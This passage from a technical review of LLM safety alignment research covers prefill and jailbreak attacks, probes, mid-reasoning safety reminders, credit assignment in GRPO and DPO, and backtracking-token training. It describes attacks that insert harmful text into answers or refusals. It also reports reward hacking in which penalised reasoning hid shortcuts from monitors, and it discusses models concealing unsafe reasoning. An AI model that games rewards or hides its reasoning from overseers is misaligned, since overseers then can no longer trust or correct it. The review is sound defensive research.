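With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text. Gemma-2-9B, which had refused at most 1.3% of the time at that depth, refused between 79% and 94% of the time, depending on the set of requests. A version of Gemma trained to recover partway through an answer refused only 47% to 61% of the time.

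The harmful text was still there, and the header contains no instruction or warning. The most likely explanation is that the models learned to refuse immediately after a header, so adding a new one puts them back where that training applies. If so, the method repeats shallow safety alignment at regular intervals rather than making it deeper.

A faster version applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted header, with no extra text generated, and stops the answer if the probe indicates harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each model on 30,000 conversations, two thirds of them harmless, taking a reading every 25 tokens. On held-out conversations, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes on the last token of the answer itself did much worse.

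The probe must be very accurate because it checks a long answer many times. If one check in 200 gave a false alarm, 37 independent checks would stop 17% of harmless answers. On eight sets of harmless questions, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of Gemma's answers in any set, though many of those questions probably need only short answers. It flagged nearly every harmful prefill.

Each check took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the answer was. A separate safety model needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token response. The probe requires access to the model's activations, which many commercial services don't give to customers. With checks every 100 tokens, a user who reads the answer as it appears could see up to 100 harmful tokens before it stops.

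When the model writes a refusal after the header, a small intervention has made it turn back. If the probe stops the answer instead, the model hasn't turned back. The probe has only filtered its output, which could be done even to a model that would never refuse anything.

The difference appears in a DeepSeek reasoning model, whose refusals came back less reliably even though the probe still caught nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model kept a strong internal sense of safety. A more cautious reading is that it could still recognise harm, which Weng and colleagues showed is separate from refusing. Bringing back refusals depends on earlier safety training having linked recognising harm to refusing.

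### Reminders in the chain of thought

With a reasoning model, someone can also change the reasoning before the answer begins. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called SafeThink. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step as the main model writes it. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and samples three replacements.

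They tested it on six open models that reason about images as well as text, using four collections of jailbreaks (requests designed to get around safety training). An attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer. The success rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7% against LlamaV-o1 on one collection, and from 69.1% to 5.7% against R1-Onevision on another. In a comparison of five models, mathematical accuracy stayed almost the same (63.5% on average), and the average response took 7.9 seconds instead of 7.6.

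One experiment sampled up to 20 candidates for the next step at an unsafe point in the reasoning and kept the safest, with and without a reminder about safety. Without the reminder, even the best of 20 scored below the safety threshold on average, whereas two candidates were enough with it. The models could produce safe continuations, but these were too unlikely for repeated sampling alone to find. A reminder that didn't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", also failed.

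The experiment tested only one step ahead, so it doesn't rule out that a model would recover later without intervention. Ghosal and colleagues also chose the wording using 500 examples from the same four collections of attacks, which probably makes the results somewhat better than they would be on unfamiliar attacks.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* tested how much help models needed by allowing reminders only in the first few steps. Allowing them in the first one to three steps gave most of the benefit. A plain-language summary of the paper explains that early reasoning "sets the direction for everything after", but the experiment varied only when the reminders stopped. Every model could get one from the first step, so the results don't show what would happen if the first reminder came at the tenth. Zhang and colleagues restored refusals after up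 to 2,500 tokens of harmful text, so late correction can work, at least in well-aligned models.

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, choose the moment for a reminder by the model's own confidence. Their method, SafeRemind, calculates the entropy of the next token at the end of each line of reasoning:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely. When entropy falls below a threshold, SafeRemind inserts a randomly chosen phrase reminding the model to consider safety. It does this up to a fixed number of times. The method needs no retraining or second model. The model already calculates the token probabilities, so the only extra computation is processing the reminders and any reasoning they prompt.

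The share of answers to harmful requests that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged safe rose substantially in two small DeepSeek reasoning models:

| Test set | Qwen-7B before | Qwen-7B after | Llama-8B before | Llama-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 53.0% | 90.0% | 67.0% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench | 45.0% | 90.5% | 57.5% | 95.0% |
| AdvBench | 51.9% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 98.1% |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 75.0% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 99.0% |

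The reminders clearly work, but the evidence for their timing is weaker. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a "decision-locking" point, where the model has committed to a course and needs a prompt to reconsider. They base this on entropy being lowest just before passages where the model questioned itself, at 1.30 compared with about 1.47 on average. But the model may simply have been confident that its next word would be something like "Wait".

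Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not about the outcome. The next word can be predictable when the model could still either comply or refuse, and many wordings can be possible even when it is certain to comply. Timing reminders by entropy helps only if reminders at low-entropy points work better than the same number at random points.

Some interventions replace the model's reasoning. *SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores every reasoning step, cuts off the reasoning when a step is clearly unsafe and rewrites doubtful steps. On 195 jailbreak attempts against Qwen3-8B, this reduced successful attacks from 115 to 24. Without the rewriting, 27 attacks succeeded, so nearly all of the improvement came from the rest of the system. The model's average score on three benchmarks of general ability also fell, from 78.8% to 71.9%. The drop in successful attacks is weak evidence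 about whether the model could have recovered by itself, because other software had cut off or rewritten its reasoning.

### Derailing a refusal

A safe beginning doesn't determine the outcome either. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a short piece of harmful text partway through an ordinary refusal of a harmful request, then let the model continue. The continuation could turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has just written.

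This challenges the assumption that refusal is absorbing, but only where someone other than the model can write into the answer. The experiment doesn't show that models often abandon refusals unprompted. A service can block this attack by not letting users edit or prefill answers, and a refusal that has already ended can no longer be derailed.

The comparison with the header is also uneven, because the inserted harmful text already begins the harmful answer, while the header gives the model no safe text to continue. In both cases, though, a few tokens can outweigh hundreds of earlier ones, so a long run of harmful or safe text is poor evidence that the rest must be the same.

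### Whether the text itself can be unrecoverable

Results from *BODHI* (2026) support the view that "unrecoverable" describes a model and its sampling rule rather than a piece of text. *BODHI* inserted an irrelevant step into partial mathematics solutions and checked whether models still reached the right answer. In four pairs of models, the one trained by reinforcement learning recovered more often than the distilled one, with increases of 4% to 29%.

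How an instruction is delivered to the model can matter as much as its wording. When Jeon and colleagues inserted "Wait" or a request to try a different method into a failed solution, the model did about as well as with no insertion, and inserting "turtle" worked no worse. Success rates rose substantially when they closed the assistant's turn and sent the same words as a new user message. Their full method, which also learns where to cut off the failed solution, raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four models and six sets of mathematics problems. Its fixed instruction asks for a concise solution, so part of the gain may come from helping the model finish within the token limit.

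The failure of "Wait" in that study is compatible with the success of reminders in SafeThink and SafeRemind, because a safety reminder specifies what the model should reconsider, while "Wait" doesn't indicate where the mathematical error is. The general reminder to think again didn't work in SafeThink either.

The text still matters. With the model and sampling rule held fixed, the text alone separates a trajectory that nearly always recovers from one that almost never does. When Peng and colleagues exchanged the openings of two models' reasoning, the text mattered more than which model continued it. The chance of recovery depends on the text, the model, the sampling rule, how much room is left and what help is available, so a claim that a trajectory is unrecoverable means little unless it specifies all of these.

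Harm that is already done is the exception. Once the user has read the password email, it doesn't matter whether the model would have apologised in the next sentence or a better model would have refused. Whether the user gets to read it depends on how the service delivers its output. A service that shows each word immediately gives the user part of the email before the whole can be checked. A service that holds the answer until a check is complete can discard a fully written harmful email before anyone sees it, but every user has to wait.

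## Assigning blame to the right step

Filters and reminders change one trajectory at a time. To change what a model usually does, developers have to train it, and the training has to affect the steps that lead to harm. Credit assignment means deciding how much each step of a trajectory contributed to its final reward, and blame is negative credit.

### One reward for every token

A common form of reinforcement learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for training models in mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer $i$ gets a single reward $R_i$. GRPO then gives every token $t$ in that answer the same credit:

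$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The position $t$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every token in an answer gets the same credit. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a harmful request, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. If one answer is harmful, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each token in the harmful answer then gets a credit of −2.65, and each token in the safe answers gets +0.38.

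The alternative is to credit each step with the change it makes in the chance of harm, $h_t$. In an invented trace, a model restates a request, supposes that the user has permission, notes a risk and then writes a harmful answer. The chance of harm is 0.10 before the first step.

| Step | Chance of harm afterwards | Jump | Credit under GRPO | Credit by change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the request | 0.15 | +0.05 | −2.65 | −0.05 |
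| 2. Supposes permission | 0.80 | +0.65 | −2.65 | −0.65 |
| 3. Notes a risk | 0.75 | −0.05 | −2.65 | +0.05 |
| 4. Writes the answer | 1.00 | +0.25 | −2.65 | −0.25 |

The jumps add up to 0.90, and the supposition about permission accounts for 0.65 of that, or 72%. GRPO assigns each token in that step no more blame than it assigns tokens in the other steps. It also penalises the third step, the only one that made harm less likely.

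### Noisy but not wrong

GRPO works despite this, because the errors mostly cancel over many answers. Suppose that at the third step the model notes a risk half the time and otherwise writes a sentence that raises the chance of harm to 0.85. A harmful answer follows the note 75% of the time and the other sentence 85% of the time, so training pushes down the probability of both, but does so more often for the other sentence. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the note becomes more likely overall and the other sentence less likely.

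The same is true in general by Young's gradient theorem, because jumps at other positions add only noise to a token's gradient. (This is only approximate for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation.) Assigning credit by change in harm removes much of the noise without changing the average direction of training. In the example, the difference between 75% and 85% reaches twice its standard error only after about 125 visits to each sentence, whereas accurate step-level credit favours the note about risk from the start.

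Better credit assignment therefore speeds up learning but doesn't change what the model is learning to do. It also can't help at points the model never reaches. If a request has a 10% chance of a harmful answer, 43% of groups of eight answers will contain only safe ones, and every token in those groups gets zero credit. With a 1% chance, that happens in 92% of groups.

### Getting a signal for each step

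Running rollouts from every step is the most direct way to measure the jumps, but it takes a lot of compute. A trace of 56 sentences with ten rollouts per sentence needs 560 continuations, which together take about as much compute as 280 full answers because each starts partway through. A training run with eight answers to each of 10,000 requests would need the equivalent of 22 million answers on top of its original 80,000. The estimates would still be imprecise and would go out of date as the model changes.

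Microsoft found a cheaper way while training its Phi-4 model on problems with known answers. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls a token pivotal if it sharply changes the chance of a correct answer, and describes a search for such tokens:

1. Estimate the chance of success at both ends of a stretch of text by sampling continuations.
2. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, split the stretch in two and estimate the chance at the split.
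3. Repeat with each half, stopping when its ends are close together or it contains only one token.
4. For each pivotal position, make a preference pair from a token that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it, with all the earlier text as the prompt.

The model then learns from a comparison of single tokens rather than whole solutions. If a trace of 56 sentences contains one big jump, the search can locate it using about seven estimates instead of 56. But it can miss a rise followed by an equal fall, because the estimates at the two ends of that stretch are equal. It also finds no pivotal token when many small steps add up to a large change.

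A process reward model avoids rollouts during training by scoring each step directly. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on steps in mathematical solutions and trained a model to predict them. Out of many sampled solutions, the one this model scored highest was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers. Later researchers replaced the human labels with estimates from rollouts. A language model can also label the steps by following written instructions.

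These methods vary in how well they carry over to safety, because safety has no answer key. Rollouts carry over best, since they only need a judge for the finished output. *ThinkSafe* (2026), for example, computes its reward from a safety classifier's probability of the word "safe", divided by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". A pivotal token search could use the same reward, but it would find tokens that change the classifier's verdict, whether or not they change how harmful the output is.

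The search would also find tokens that make the model refuse everything, because a model that always refuses does perfectly on a set of harmful requests. This problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where a model can't do well by giving the same answer to every problem. The search would therefore need to include harmless requests too, with a reward for answering them.

Labels for single steps are harder to transfer. A wrong step in algebra is wrong whatever follows, but supposing that a user has permission is not wrong in itself, and its effect depends on what the model does next. Ghosal and colleagues used a safety model to score reasoning steps so they could insert reminders. This is a reasonable use, but the score measures how unsafe the text looks, not how much a step changed the outcome.

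Automatic judges are also less accurate on reasoning than on answers. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with labels from five people on 100 outputs from a small DeepSeek reasoning model. GPT-4o agreed with the people on 90% of answers and 85% of reasoning traces, Llama Guard on 86% and 80%, and a classifier built for the HarmBench test set on 87% and 63%. With only 100 outputs, a five-point difference could be chance for any one judge, but all six did worse on reasoning. A judge that errs on 15% of whole traces will probably make many errors when it has to label every sentence.

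### Replacing the step that went wrong

Several safety methods edit a bad trajectory at the step that seems to have caused the harm, without measuring jumps. Yichi Zhang and colleagues describe one such method, Intervened Preference Optimization, in *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* (2026). The method finds a step where the reasoning turns towards compliance and replaces it with one that raises a safety concern. The model continues from there, and the original and corrected trajectories become a preference pair.

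The two trajectories are identical up to the replaced step, which puts the blame in the right place without any per-step scores. Let $s$ be the shared text, $w$ the corrected continuation and $l$ the original one. In DPO, the log-probabilities of $s$ appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave

$$\log \frac{\pi(w \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x, s)} - \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x, s)}.$$

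Training therefore applies only to the replaced step and the text after it. In the four-step trace, replacing the supposition about permission would exclude the restated request from training, but everything after the supposition, including the note about risk, would still be blamed along with it. If the method picks the wrong step, the real cause may be in the earlier shared text, which is excluded from training.

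The intervention also supplies safe continuations that sampling might not find. Ghosal and colleagues seldom found a safe next step by sampling alone, so a group of eight answers sampled without it may contain no safe example to learn from.

Mao and colleagues, who found that models often recognise a risk and then talk themselves into complying, designed a related method called Chain-of-Guardrail. It starts with 15,000 harmful requests and the model's own reasoning about them, which it divides into risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy. A classifier identifies how the model talked itself into complying, and the same model then repairs the trace in one of two ways:

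- Safety Recomposition keeps the risk awareness and rewrites the analysis and strategy. Training covers the whole corrected trace and the safe answer.
- Safety Backtrack keeps the original reasoning and adds a self-check at the end, followed by a safe answer. Training covers only the self-check and the answer.

Safety Backtrack masks the loss on the unsafe reasoning, dropping those tokens from the sum that training minimises. The unsafe text stays in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to write it.

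For Qwen3-32B, the average results on five tests of harmful requests and four tests of science, mathematics and programming were:

| Training | Attack success | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8% |
| SafeChain | 38.8% | 77.2% |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0% |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0% |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6% |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9% |

SafeChain, STAR-1 and SafeKey are earlier methods for making reasoning models safer. SafeKey reached almost the same attack success rate as Safety Backtrack but lost nearly 11 points of reasoning ability. Safety Backtrack lost about two points and Safety Recomposition about one. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request, remained the hardest test. Its success rate fell from 80.4% to 17.1% with Safety Recomposition and to 23.2% with Safety Backtrack.

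These good results don't show that targeting the right step produced them. The earlier methods used different training examples, while Chain-of-Guardrail's came mostly from the model being trained, which may be enough to explain why the model kept its reasoning ability. A fairer comparison would have the same model rewrite its entire reasoning for the same 15,000 requests. The main comparison also has no over-refusal test, so some of the added safety may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

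In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B, Mao and colleagues trained on the same Safety Backtrack traces with and without the mask, which excludes the unsafe reasoning from training. Without it, attack success rose from 8.0% to 22.4% on WildJailbreak and from 26.8% to 59.8% with PAIR. The traces ended in the same self-check and safe answer either way, so training on the unsafe reasoning made the difference. The choice of training tokens therefore matters a great deal, though the experiment tested this only for two long stretches of text.

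### Separate scores for reasoning and answer

Dividing a trajectory into just reasoning and answer is simpler, because special tokens already separate the two. Scoring only the answer can reward harmful reasoning. When Yun and colleagues gave StrongREJECT requests to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 25.2% of its outputs combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer, while only 1.3% combined safe reasoning with an unsafe answer. The 25.2% is far higher than the 0.84% that *Chain of Risk* reported for the same model, probably because nearly all the StrongREJECT requests are harmful and GPT-4o gave only a verdict of safe or unsafe.

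Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, divide the blame according to how much each part differs within a preference pair. A judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and of the answer in both trajectories. If $d_r$ is the difference between the two reasoning scores and $d_a$ the difference between the two answer scores, the weights are

$$w_r = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a}, \qquad w_a = \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a}.$$

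Training then minimises $w_r$ times the DPO loss on the reasoning plus $w_a$ times the DPO loss on the answer. If the rejected trajectory is worse by 1 point in its reasoning and by 4 in its answer, $w_r$ is 0.2 and $w_a$ is 0.8.

The formula gives a negative weight when one trajectory has the better reasoning and the other has the better answer. Suppose the rejected trajectory's answer is worse by 3 points but its reasoning is better by 1 point. The weights are then −0.5 for the reasoning and 1.5 for the answer. The negative weight does favour the better reasoning, but it makes training increase a loss that has no upper limit. The weights also grow without bound as the two differences come closer to cancelling. A mismatch between reasoning and answer is the problem the method is meant to solve, and Hu and colleagues found it in about 15% of failures.

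They first trained four models on examples with safety reasoning, then applied either ordinary DPO or their weighted version. Average attack success across 20 kinds of jailbreak was:

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

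The two large gains, for Llama-2 and Mistral, come mainly from requests in other languages. Weighting cut attack success on those requests from 26.4% to 4.1% in Llama-2 and from 13.4% to 1.7% in Mistral. On plain requests and attempts at persuasion, ordinary DPO did slightly better in Llama-2. It isn't clear why dividing blame between reasoning and answer would help mostly with requests in other languages, so the weighting may have helped for some other reason.

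The published table also shows Mistral's general-knowledge score falling from 55.4% to 41.5% under ordinary DPO, but only to 54.7% with weighting. However, Mistral's average and spread under ordinary DPO match Llama-2's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error, so the apparent advantage is weak evidence that weighting preserves knowledge.

Yun and colleagues compare five responses at once instead of two. Their method scores each response's reasoning and answer from 1 to 5, then trains the model to favour responses with safer reasoning and, separately, those with safer answers. Another training term uses the lower of the two scores, so a safe answer can't make up for unsafe reasoning. The method averages over the tokens in each part so that long reasoning doesn't outweigh a short answer. It reduced both unsafe reasoning and unsafe answers in three models.

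This works only if the five candidates differ. Yun and colleagues kept a request only if both parts varied by at least one point across the candidates. Of 3,000 harmful requests, that left about 1,550 for each of two DeepSeek models and 877 for Qwen3-8B. Even though the candidates were sampled at five temperatures to increase variety, the DeepSeek models learned nothing from about half of the requests, and Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 71%.

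A training method can score reasoning without assigning credit to individual steps. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that examines each sentence of the reasoning. A sentence counts as safety-aware only if it recognises harmful intent and uses this to refuse, stop or redirect. People agreed with the judge 95% of the time. But the training combines the scores for reasoning and answer into one reward and, as in GRPO, spreads it evenly over all tokens, so safety-aware sentences get no more credit than the others.

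*SAVeR²* also uses several safety rewards, with GPT-4o as the judge. On WildJailbreak, it raised the safety score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 84% to 100%. Showing that better credit assignment caused its gains, or those of the other methods with richer rewards, would require a comparison that changes only where the credit goes.

### How fine the credit should be

Assigning credit in more detail isn't always better. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that a preference score for a whole response is too noisy to divide directly among tokens. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and those judgements apply to sentences. Dividing the score more finely can turn small errors in the reward model into large, unstable changes to particular words.

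Their method divides the reward among sentences first:

1. Replace each sentence with several alternatives and record how the reward for the whole response changes.
2. Use those changes to estimate how strongly the sentence's meaning affects the reward.
3. Give each sentence a share of the total reward with a bargaining formula that prevents any sentence from being squeezed out.
4. Let a small network divide each sentence's share among its tokens, with weights that add up to 1.

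Chen and colleagues report more stable training on general preference data, with about the same answer quality. This supports using sentences as steps, but the method suits harmful trajectories poorly for two reasons. Every share is positive, so every sentence in a badly scored response gets some blame, as under GRPO. The note about risk in the four-step trace would still lose credit, though perhaps less than the other steps. The method also deliberately spreads the reward, even though a single step may deserve 72% of the blame.

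The bigger problem is that it replaces a sentence and leaves the rest of the response unchanged. In the password example, removing the excuse about a security drill would leave the finished email in place, and a judge would still score it as harmful. The method would then blame the email instead of the reasoning that led to it. Rollouts measure the effect of the excuse properly because they let the model write a new ending.

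*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) weights individual tokens without any rollouts. During training on refusals, it gives more weight to tokens that are much more likely under a safety-trained model than under a reference model. This takes little compute because it needs only the probabilities from two existing models. But the weights measure where those models differ, not which tokens prevent harm. If the safety-trained model is shallowly aligned, the largest weights on an ordinary refusal will probably fall on its opening words, where training already has most of its effect.

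### Penalised thoughts can disappear from view

Any method that penalises unsafe reasoning faces the objection that a model may stop writing unsafe thoughts without changing what it does. Developers would then lose the warning signs while the unsafe behaviour continued.

Google saw this happen when a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached a model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by getting a broken program to pass its tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measures the effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model.

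Words about hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common ($1.26 \times 0.364 / 0.112$), while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Someone monitoring the run by counting words about hacking would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

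In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause. But this evidence comes from one small run, and Gemini models may be unusually prone to the effect. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that these models have stronger control over what their reasoning shows than OpenAI's models do.

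Suppose two trajectories lead to the same answer, but only one discusses the plan openly. A penalty of $c$ on open discussion gives the silent trajectory an advantage of $c$, whether the answer is good or bad. The penalty reduces bad answers only if the model can't reach them silently.

In Google's reward-hacking case, the tests still rewarded the shortcut, so the model had a reason to keep taking it. Safety training on harmful requests penalises the harmful answer itself, so a model that hides its reasoning but still writes the password email loses the reward anyway. The danger is greatest where the judge misses harm in the answer, such as when a user disguises a request or splits it into innocent-looking parts. The reasoning may then contain the only visible sign of a problem, and a penalty on unsafe reasoning would train the model to remove that sign.

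The safety methods could have this effect without it showing in their headline results. Zhou and colleagues count how often the reasoning and the answer differ in safety, but they combine the two kinds of mismatch. Suppose training cut the share of unsafe reasoning with a safe answer from 25.2% to 5%, and raised the share of safe reasoning with an unsafe answer from 1.3% to 5%. The total would fall from 26.5% to 10%, even though the second kind, which is the hardest to spot, had nearly quadrupled.

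Their rule for safe reasoning would also be easy to satisfy if it were used in a reward. It counts a whole trace as safe if one sentence is safety-aware, so a model could write that sentence and then continue towards a harmful answer. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) limits this risk by ranking a safe answer with an explicit safety analysis above a safe answer without one, and by adding a bonus for the quality of the analysis only when the answer is safe. The model can still learn to add an analysis that has no influence on what it does.

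Hu and colleagues closed the reasoning section before their trained models could write anything in it, and the models' answers stayed safe. This is reassuring about attacks that skip the reasoning, but it also means that the safe answers didn't require written reasoning, so a monitor shouldn't rely on the reasoning to explain them.

### Credit for effects instead of appearances

Judging a step only by its effect on the answer avoids much of the problem. An unsafe-looking sentence gets no blame if it doesn't change the chance of harm, as when the model announces a decision to comply that it has already made. If the model replaces an openly stated excuse with a bland sentence that leads to harm just as often, the bland sentence gets the same blame, so the model gains nothing by hiding the excuse.

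The credits for a whole trajectory also add up to $h_0 - \text{Harm}(y)$, so two trajectories with the same final harm get the same total regardless of how their text reads. A penalty on unsafe text breaks this equality.

This only works if the judge scores the answer alone. If it also scores the reasoning, steps are again penalised for being unsafe rather than judged by their effects. A developer that shows reasoning to users, as DeepSeek does, has good reason to penalise dangerous material in it, though the reasoning may become less candid. There is much less to gain from this penalty if the developer keeps the raw reasoning private.

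A second difficulty is that rollouts take a lot of compute, so developers will want to train a model to predict $h_t$ from the text instead. The model learns which sentences tend to come before harm, and it could assign more blame to an open excuse than to a bland one just because the open one is easier to recognise. Checking some of its predictions against fresh rollouts would catch this.

Another option is to reward correction, but a model that gets a bonus whenever it identifies a mistake can earn more by making one first. Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of harm avoids this problem. If the chance rises from 0.10 to 0.80 and then returns to 0.10, the model loses 0.70 and regains 0.70, so it gains nothing by making the mistake deliberately.

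Safety Backtrack avoids the bonus because it learns from fixed examples. Its mask removes direct pressure on the unsafe reasoning, so training doesn't directly push the model to hide it. Safety Recomposition is more concerning because it teaches the model to write safe analysis where it would have written an excuse. The large fall in attack success shows that it changed the answers as well as the appearance of the reasoning. But Mao and colleagues' results don't show whether the remaining harmful answers became harder to spot. Testing this would require collecting harmful answers from before and after training and counting how many follow reasoning with no visible sign of risk.

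## Training models to recover after going wrong

Even with better credit assignment, a model can't learn to recover from unsafe text it almost never writes, so developers have to supply unsafe beginnings or collect the few that occur. Their methods differ in where the beginnings come from and what the model must do next.

### Refusals in the middle of an answer

Qi and colleagues, who described shallow alignment in 2024, also proposed a simple remedy that they call safety recovery examples. They collected 256 triplets, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to write $r$ directly after $x$. Qi and colleagues put the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer between the two and minimised

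$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The number $k$ was zero in half the cases and otherwise from 1 to 100. The second part of the loss covers harmless requests $x'$, paired with the answers $y'$ that the model gave before this training, which helps preserve its ordinary behaviour. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the harmless examples had most of the weight.

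The loss on the triplets covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful tokens. The resulting examples read strangely. In the password case, the first lines of the email would run straight into "I cannot fulfill your request". Ordinary training data lacks such examples because people wouldn't write them and a model would hardly ever sample them.

After this training, Llama-2's chat version gave harmful answers to 2.8% of requests with five prefilled tokens, down from 42.1%, and to 4.5% with 40, down from 57.0%. It also diverged much more from the base model at later tokens. The training helped less against an attack that optimises extra text in the request, which succeeded for 18.4% of requests, compared with 36.5% before. The model lost little usefulness. In a general comparison with an older model, judges preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8%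 before the training.

The longest prefill in that test was well within the 100 tokens used in training. Jiawei Zhang and colleagues tested much longer prefills and found that models with this kind of training refused only about 40% to 60% of the time after 500 tokens. They conclude that the training merely moves the point of failure deeper. But the original Gemma-2-9B almost never refused at that depth, so a good part of the ability carried over to longer prefills. The training also didn't make Gemma more cautious with harmless requests. Gemma wrongly refused 12.8% of those in the XSTest set, compared with 14.0% before.

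### Deleting the unsafe text

If a model refuses partway through writing a harmful email, the user still has the part already written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models a way to retract such text by adding a special reset token to their vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software around it discards the earlier text and returns only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer reply.

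Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model sees a request and an unsafe beginning and learns to write the reset token followed by a safe answer. A safety classifier picks the unsafe beginning by checking random cuts of a harmful answer until one counts as unsafe. The second stage uses DPO with two kinds of preference pair:

- After an unsafe beginning, resetting and answering safely is better than continuing.
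- After a safe beginning, continuing is better than resetting and then answering unsafely.

The two answers in each pair share the same beginning, so the beginning's log-probabilities cancel, as they do in the step-level preference methods. The DPO loss therefore doesn't directly reward the model for writing the unsafe beginning. But in the other kind of pair, the rejected answer has two faults, the needless reset and the unsafe text after it, so the model can learn to avoid the unsafe text without learning to avoid the reset.

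Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B in this way and compared them with models that had the same training without resets. On 1,033 harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma. The supervised stage alone had little effect because the models rarely used the token. Llama reset in 0.2% of its answers after that stage and in 49.9% after DPO.

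Since only about 5% of answers were unsafe without resets, many of those resets must have been unnecessary, unless the training had also made the model start its answers unsafely more often. The researchers attribute the high reset rate to false alarms. On these harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Slightly lowering the probability of the reset token removed most of this slowdown and kept safety at a similar level. On tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

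*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that starting again from nothing is wasteful when the problem is one phrase in several pages. It proposes that the model go back to any earlier point and write a safe replacement for the passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this method. The model writes one token for the kind of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. A separate program removes that many tokens from the text on its way to the user, and the model carries on writing.

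The researchers make the first training examples by taking a good answer from the model they want to train and inserting a harmful passage where it fits the context. Because they have the original answer, they know exactly where the deletion should start and how the text should continue. An older way of making the examples had damaged the model, and a judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary version only 28.2% of the time. With the new examples, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 49.4% of the time.

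Reinforcement learning follows, with a language model as critic and these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deletes unsafe text and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deletes unsafe text but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes text that was safe | −0.5 |
| Leaves unsafe text in place | −1 |

In Llama 3 8B, an attack that inserts harmful text partway through the answer succeeded 81% of the time before training and 3% after training with backtracking. Ordinary reinforcement learning without backtracking reduced the success rate only to 61%. The supervised examples alone had already reduced it to 5%, so nearly all the benefit on this test came from teaching the model to delete the harmful text rather than from the reward.

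### A penalty for failing to turn back

Young, whose gradient theorems explain why standard training stays shallow, derives a different remedy. It adds a term to the training objective that the model can reduce only by becoming more likely to turn back from harmful text:

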